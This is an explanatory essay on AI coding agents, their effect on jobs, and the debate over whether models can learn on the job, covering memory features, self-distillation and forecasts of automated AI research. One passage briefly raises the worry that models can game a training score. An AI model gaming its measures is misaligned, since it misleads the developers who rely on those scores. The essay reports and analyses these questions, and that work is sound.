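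More recent figures show how much AI use has moved from chatbots to agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. Agents accounted for 1.1 quadrillion of them. Many agents write code, but the total includes other work, so it doesn't measure coding's share. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers may not be typical.

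Engineers use AI heavily. Willison predicted that half of them would be writing 95% of their code with AI, and he now thinks this has happened, at least among the engineers he can observe, who are probably unusually keen users.

### What has happened to jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares employment across occupations using US payroll records. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had fared much better. Employment had also fallen among young customer service workers. The decline among young developers began before coding agents worked well, and it followed a hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates, so it is hard to say how much of it AI caused.

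Tsyvinski estimated each company's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moves with weekly agent use, and compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a major upgrade to Anthropic's coding agent, the figure was 4.73%. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not significant for senior ones.

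The timing around Claude Code is suggestive, and broader AI use showed no significant link once the study accounted for agents. But the results describe whole companies, not developers specifically. A share price that moves with the use of agents may also reflect something else about the company, such as how investors feel about technology. Fewer job advertisements can mean that a company is hiring more slowly or that fewer people are leaving.

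Other evidence suggests that the total effect on employment has been small so far. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that executives in an international survey saw almost no net change in employment from AI over three years, although 78% of their firms used it. Losses in some jobs could have been offset by gains in others. Cheaper software may also lead people to want more of it. In June, Karpathy noticed his own demand for software "growing substantially" while trying Claude Fable 5, according to a post quoted by Willison. If companies react the same way, they could automate most coding and still need many engineers.

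Call centres are a useful comparison because Karpathy named them as a likely early case of automation. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Yet The Straits Times reported in November that, according to the Philippine industry association, its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

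The two figures are compatible, partly because the Philippine figure also covers other outsourced office work. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to cheaper ones while using chatbots to handle more of them. In that case, the employment totals would look much the same whether a worker in Ohio lost a job to a chatbot, to a worker in Manila, or to a worker in Manila using a chatbot.

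## Does weak learning on the job hold back coding less than other work?

AI models already do many professional tasks well, yet they have replaced few whole jobs. Patel explained this in June 2025 by arguing that people are valuable at work mainly because they keep getting better at it. Employees learn how the company operates, examine their own mistakes and pick up small efficiencies. A model starts each session with the same weights and an almost empty context window (the text it can take into account at once). It lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job after its training has ended.

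### Subtasks without jobs

Patel drew this argument partly from producing his own podcast. A model could clean up a transcript passably, but he had no way to teach it his preferences, so he still paid a person. His editors had become very good by noticing what the audience liked, without anyone having to build an RL environment for each part of their work.

Users can write better instructions for a model, but Patel compares this to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become, because playing takes practice.

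Models adapt within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its early suggestions were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

Patel concluded that models would take over many subtasks but couldn't work as employees. Bricken had told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on them. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. His prediction can't be tested now because progress didn't stall. Besides his 2028 forecast for a small business's taxes, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

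By February 2026, Patel rated models perhaps seven out of ten at picking clips, up from five. They had improved through new releases, and he still couldn't train a model as he would an employee.

### Does the codebase serve as memory?

Coding agents have the same weakness. When a session gets long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The guide *Anthropic Context Engineering* says the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent also gets the five files it used most recently. Patel granted that summaries suit software better than other fields because software is text-based. Even so, Claude Code often reversed a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

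In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei doubted that people would blame coding agents' remaining limits on a lack of learning on the job. He said some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and few users complained that Claude was unfamiliar with their project. Patel suggested that coding is special because the codebase, the full body of a project's code, acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Amodei replied that if a model learns from reading the codebase what a new employee takes six months to learn, then it has done that learning in its context window.

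The two largely agree about coding but differ over how much other work resembles it. Amodei thinks a future AI could learn to edit Patel's videos by studying old episodes, past edits and viewers' comments, and by asking the staff questions. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that this would take one to three years. This approach would work only if the records and the staff's answers contain most of what an experienced editor knows.

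One software company's experience supports the idea that a codebase can serve as an agent's memory. In *Agentics*, the programmer theahura (2026) describes building a product around the belief that past conversations with coding agents were more valuable than the code itself. The company found that letting agents search those conversations didn't help them with software tasks, as long as they had other sources of context.

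Patel cited contrary evidence, a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. They were working on projects they already knew, where their memory should give them the greatest advantage over a model that has only the files. But the study predates the improvement in coding agents in late 2025. Amodei estimated in February that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

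A codebase shows what the software does, but often not why. Programmers can easily fix part of this. A comment explaining Patel's optimisation, or a speed test that fails when someone removes it, would protect it in the next session. But a video editor can't write a test for a host's taste, and a software engineer can't write one for which customer requests matter or whom to consult before changing the billing system. Weak continual learning therefore probably holds back coding less than it holds back most office work, but that advantage doesn't extend to all of software engineering.

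### Training skills in one by one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI wasn't close if they couldn't, because people can start work without first rehearsing every program they might use.

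Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers and terminals, it is cheaper to train a skill once for all users than to have every copy learn it separately at every company. But he argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist has many other small tasks, so it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for each of them.

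Amodei gave a different answer in February. He said the environments are meant to help models generalise, rather than to cover every skill. GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of fiction, generalised poorly, and GPT-2 generalised much better after training on a broad sample of the web. He expects RL to generalise better in the same way as the range of tasks widens. If he is right, a company that buys an Excel environment hasn't necessarily given up on models learning on the job.

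Training a model once for all users works especially well for coding, because programmers around the world share languages and tools. It works less well when a company has its own undocumented systems, which the model has to learn on the job.

### Would automated coding solve the problem?

Two AI forecasters replied in detail to Patel's June 2025 essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, thought he and Patel seriously disagreed only about when continual learning would arrive. He gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass human coders early that year and speed up research on algorithms so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 could come within months. He expected the first versions of continual learning to be crude, with companies retraining a model every week, and later every day, partly on data from its real work.

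The first half of Kokotajlo's prediction is going roughly as he expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that AI use probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The second half hasn't happened yet. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described models as "largely static" once deployed. But Kokotajlo's date is two years away, and he has since become more bullish.

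Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the difference between how humans and models learn was one of degree. People notice from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement that something went well or badly, and adjust. RL could work in the same way, but models judge their own work less reliably and improve less from a given amount of experience. They were getting better at both.

He also argued that other weaknesses held coding agents back more than weak learning on the job did. In mid-2025 the agents couldn't match what a person does in three hours of software work, which is too little time for learning on the job to matter much. They fell short mostly because they got confused or managed the task badly.

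This has held up well. Agents have since become far better at long coding tasks, and none of the improvements Karpathy credited for this requires a model's weights to change while it works. Greenblatt's claim that some fine-tuning and a little RL would solve Patel's podcast tasks looks less certain after Matuschak's disappointment with flashcards, although flashcards may be a harder case.

### Fitting six months into the context window

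If models learn well within a session, developers could try making the session last for months. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. In June 2026, Patel considered whether a model could keep six months of experience in its context window and never need its weights updated. Amodei had told him that a million tokens already equals days or weeks of human reading, and that longer windows were an engineering problem.

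The main cost is computer memory. As a model reads, it stores numbers for every token so that it can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Patel gives its size for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model with 70 billion weights, as 320 KB per token. For a context of 10 million tokens:

320 KB × 10,000,000 = 3.2 TB

The weights take up about 140 GB, at two bytes each, so the cache for this one session would be about 23 times the size of the model. Another user with a different history would need another cache. Pretraining compresses text far more, since the weights take up only about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens of training text. The cache uses roughly 35 million times as many bits per token.

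Newer designs reduce the memory and computation needed, for example by compressing the cache or having the model attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Separately, Anthropic says models remain capable at longer contexts but may be less precise at finding information and at reasoning across long stretches of text.

Coding agents are less exposed to both problems because they can search the repository and open the files they need instead of keeping a whole project in context. An agent learning a host's taste in video has no such files unless someone has written the lessons down.

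### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

Patel doubts that an ever-growing cache can replace changes to the weights. People compress what they see into intuitions instead of storing all of it, which he thinks helps them generalise. But ordinary weight updates need far more data than one job provides. His example of a product that does learn in use is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It handles over 400 million requests a day, all of which train it to predict which edits people accept. Coding has an advantage here too, because each accepted or rejected suggestion is an automatic score.

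One proposed way to learn from much less data is on-policy self-distillation:

1. A model works through a long session with a user. The copy that still has the session in its context becomes the teacher.
2. A copy without that context becomes the student and attempts a real task.
3. At each token of the attempt, the training software compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible next tokens.
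4. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the user explained during the session why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. When the student reaches that code, it might give a 60% probability to deleting it, while the teacher gives 5%. Training lowers the student's probability, and after enough updates, the model leaves the code alone even in a new session.

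The method needs no test or other outside checker, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score for a whole rollout. It also avoids training the model to recite the session's transcript, which would be a poor way to learn a job. Once the student makes a mistake, though, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken, so the feedback becomes less useful. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards.

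The student can also learn only the teacher's interpretation, so if the teacher misread the user, training would build that error into the student's weights. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) points out that saved notes are easier to inspect, correct and undo.

### What companies had released by late 2026

Patel predicted that companies would release an early, broken form of continual learning well before anything that learns like a person. The main products so far rely on saved text. Anthropic added memory to its hosted agents in April 2026 and a feature called "dreaming" in May, according to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*. Dreaming searches across past sessions and several agents for recurring mistakes and useful habits, whereas compaction summarises a single conversation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex also writes text files about past sessions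 and merges them later, according to ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026).

Anthropic has promoted memory and dreaming as ways to turn agents into "self-learning systems". But the model's weights stay the same, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report on the Chinese site DoNews. In the Anthropic tests it describes on the video game Pokémon Red, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept about ten files, mostly plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, so its better notes explain only part of the difference.

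Notes can also make an agent perform worse. Claude once recorded the wrong location for a building and kept going in circles until dreaming corrected the note. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

Research on changing a model's weights is further from everyday use. Lorica describes an experiment in which a small model trained with guidance from a stronger one. When two users shared the same learner, its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%, though part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes Google's approach, which alternates between taking in new data and a "sleep" phase. In that phase, the model moves recent memories into more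 stable weights and activates extra weights, so that new knowledge is less likely to overwrite old.

Patel also uses the word "dreaming", but for a much more ambitious process in which a model builds simulations of its work and updates its weights by practising in them. He doesn't think a model can gain new skills by passing itself notes, which is also the point of the saxophone example. Notes seem to work best for facts and tested procedures, and coding depends on a lot of both.

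### Patel's change of view

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030, though he had not come to believe that models could learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

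The speed of progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind, and he thinks AI research suits models even better. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, which AI has so far shown little ability to produce. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can find out by experiment. A model that excels at such experiments could therefore speed up AI development without being good at other jobs, and the resulting models would be better at everything.

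This is close to Kokotajlo's argument and to one that Patel had rejected in December 2025, when he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to build human-level AI.

Cindy Wu objected on X that defining the measure is most of the work. Someone has to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't game, and supply the data and environments that make the score meaningful. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. On data, he cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. The main data improvements were in filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning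 researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

His answer is convincing for pretraining, but less so for the professional skills that companies add afterwards. AI companies still depend on hired experts for those skills, as Patel himself stressed in December. His measures also don't directly test whether a model understands an employer better after six months. A new game comes closest, but it has clear rules and a score.

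Other observers expect the benefits to be mainly in engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large-scale AI training within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to dramatically change the nature of the models. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.
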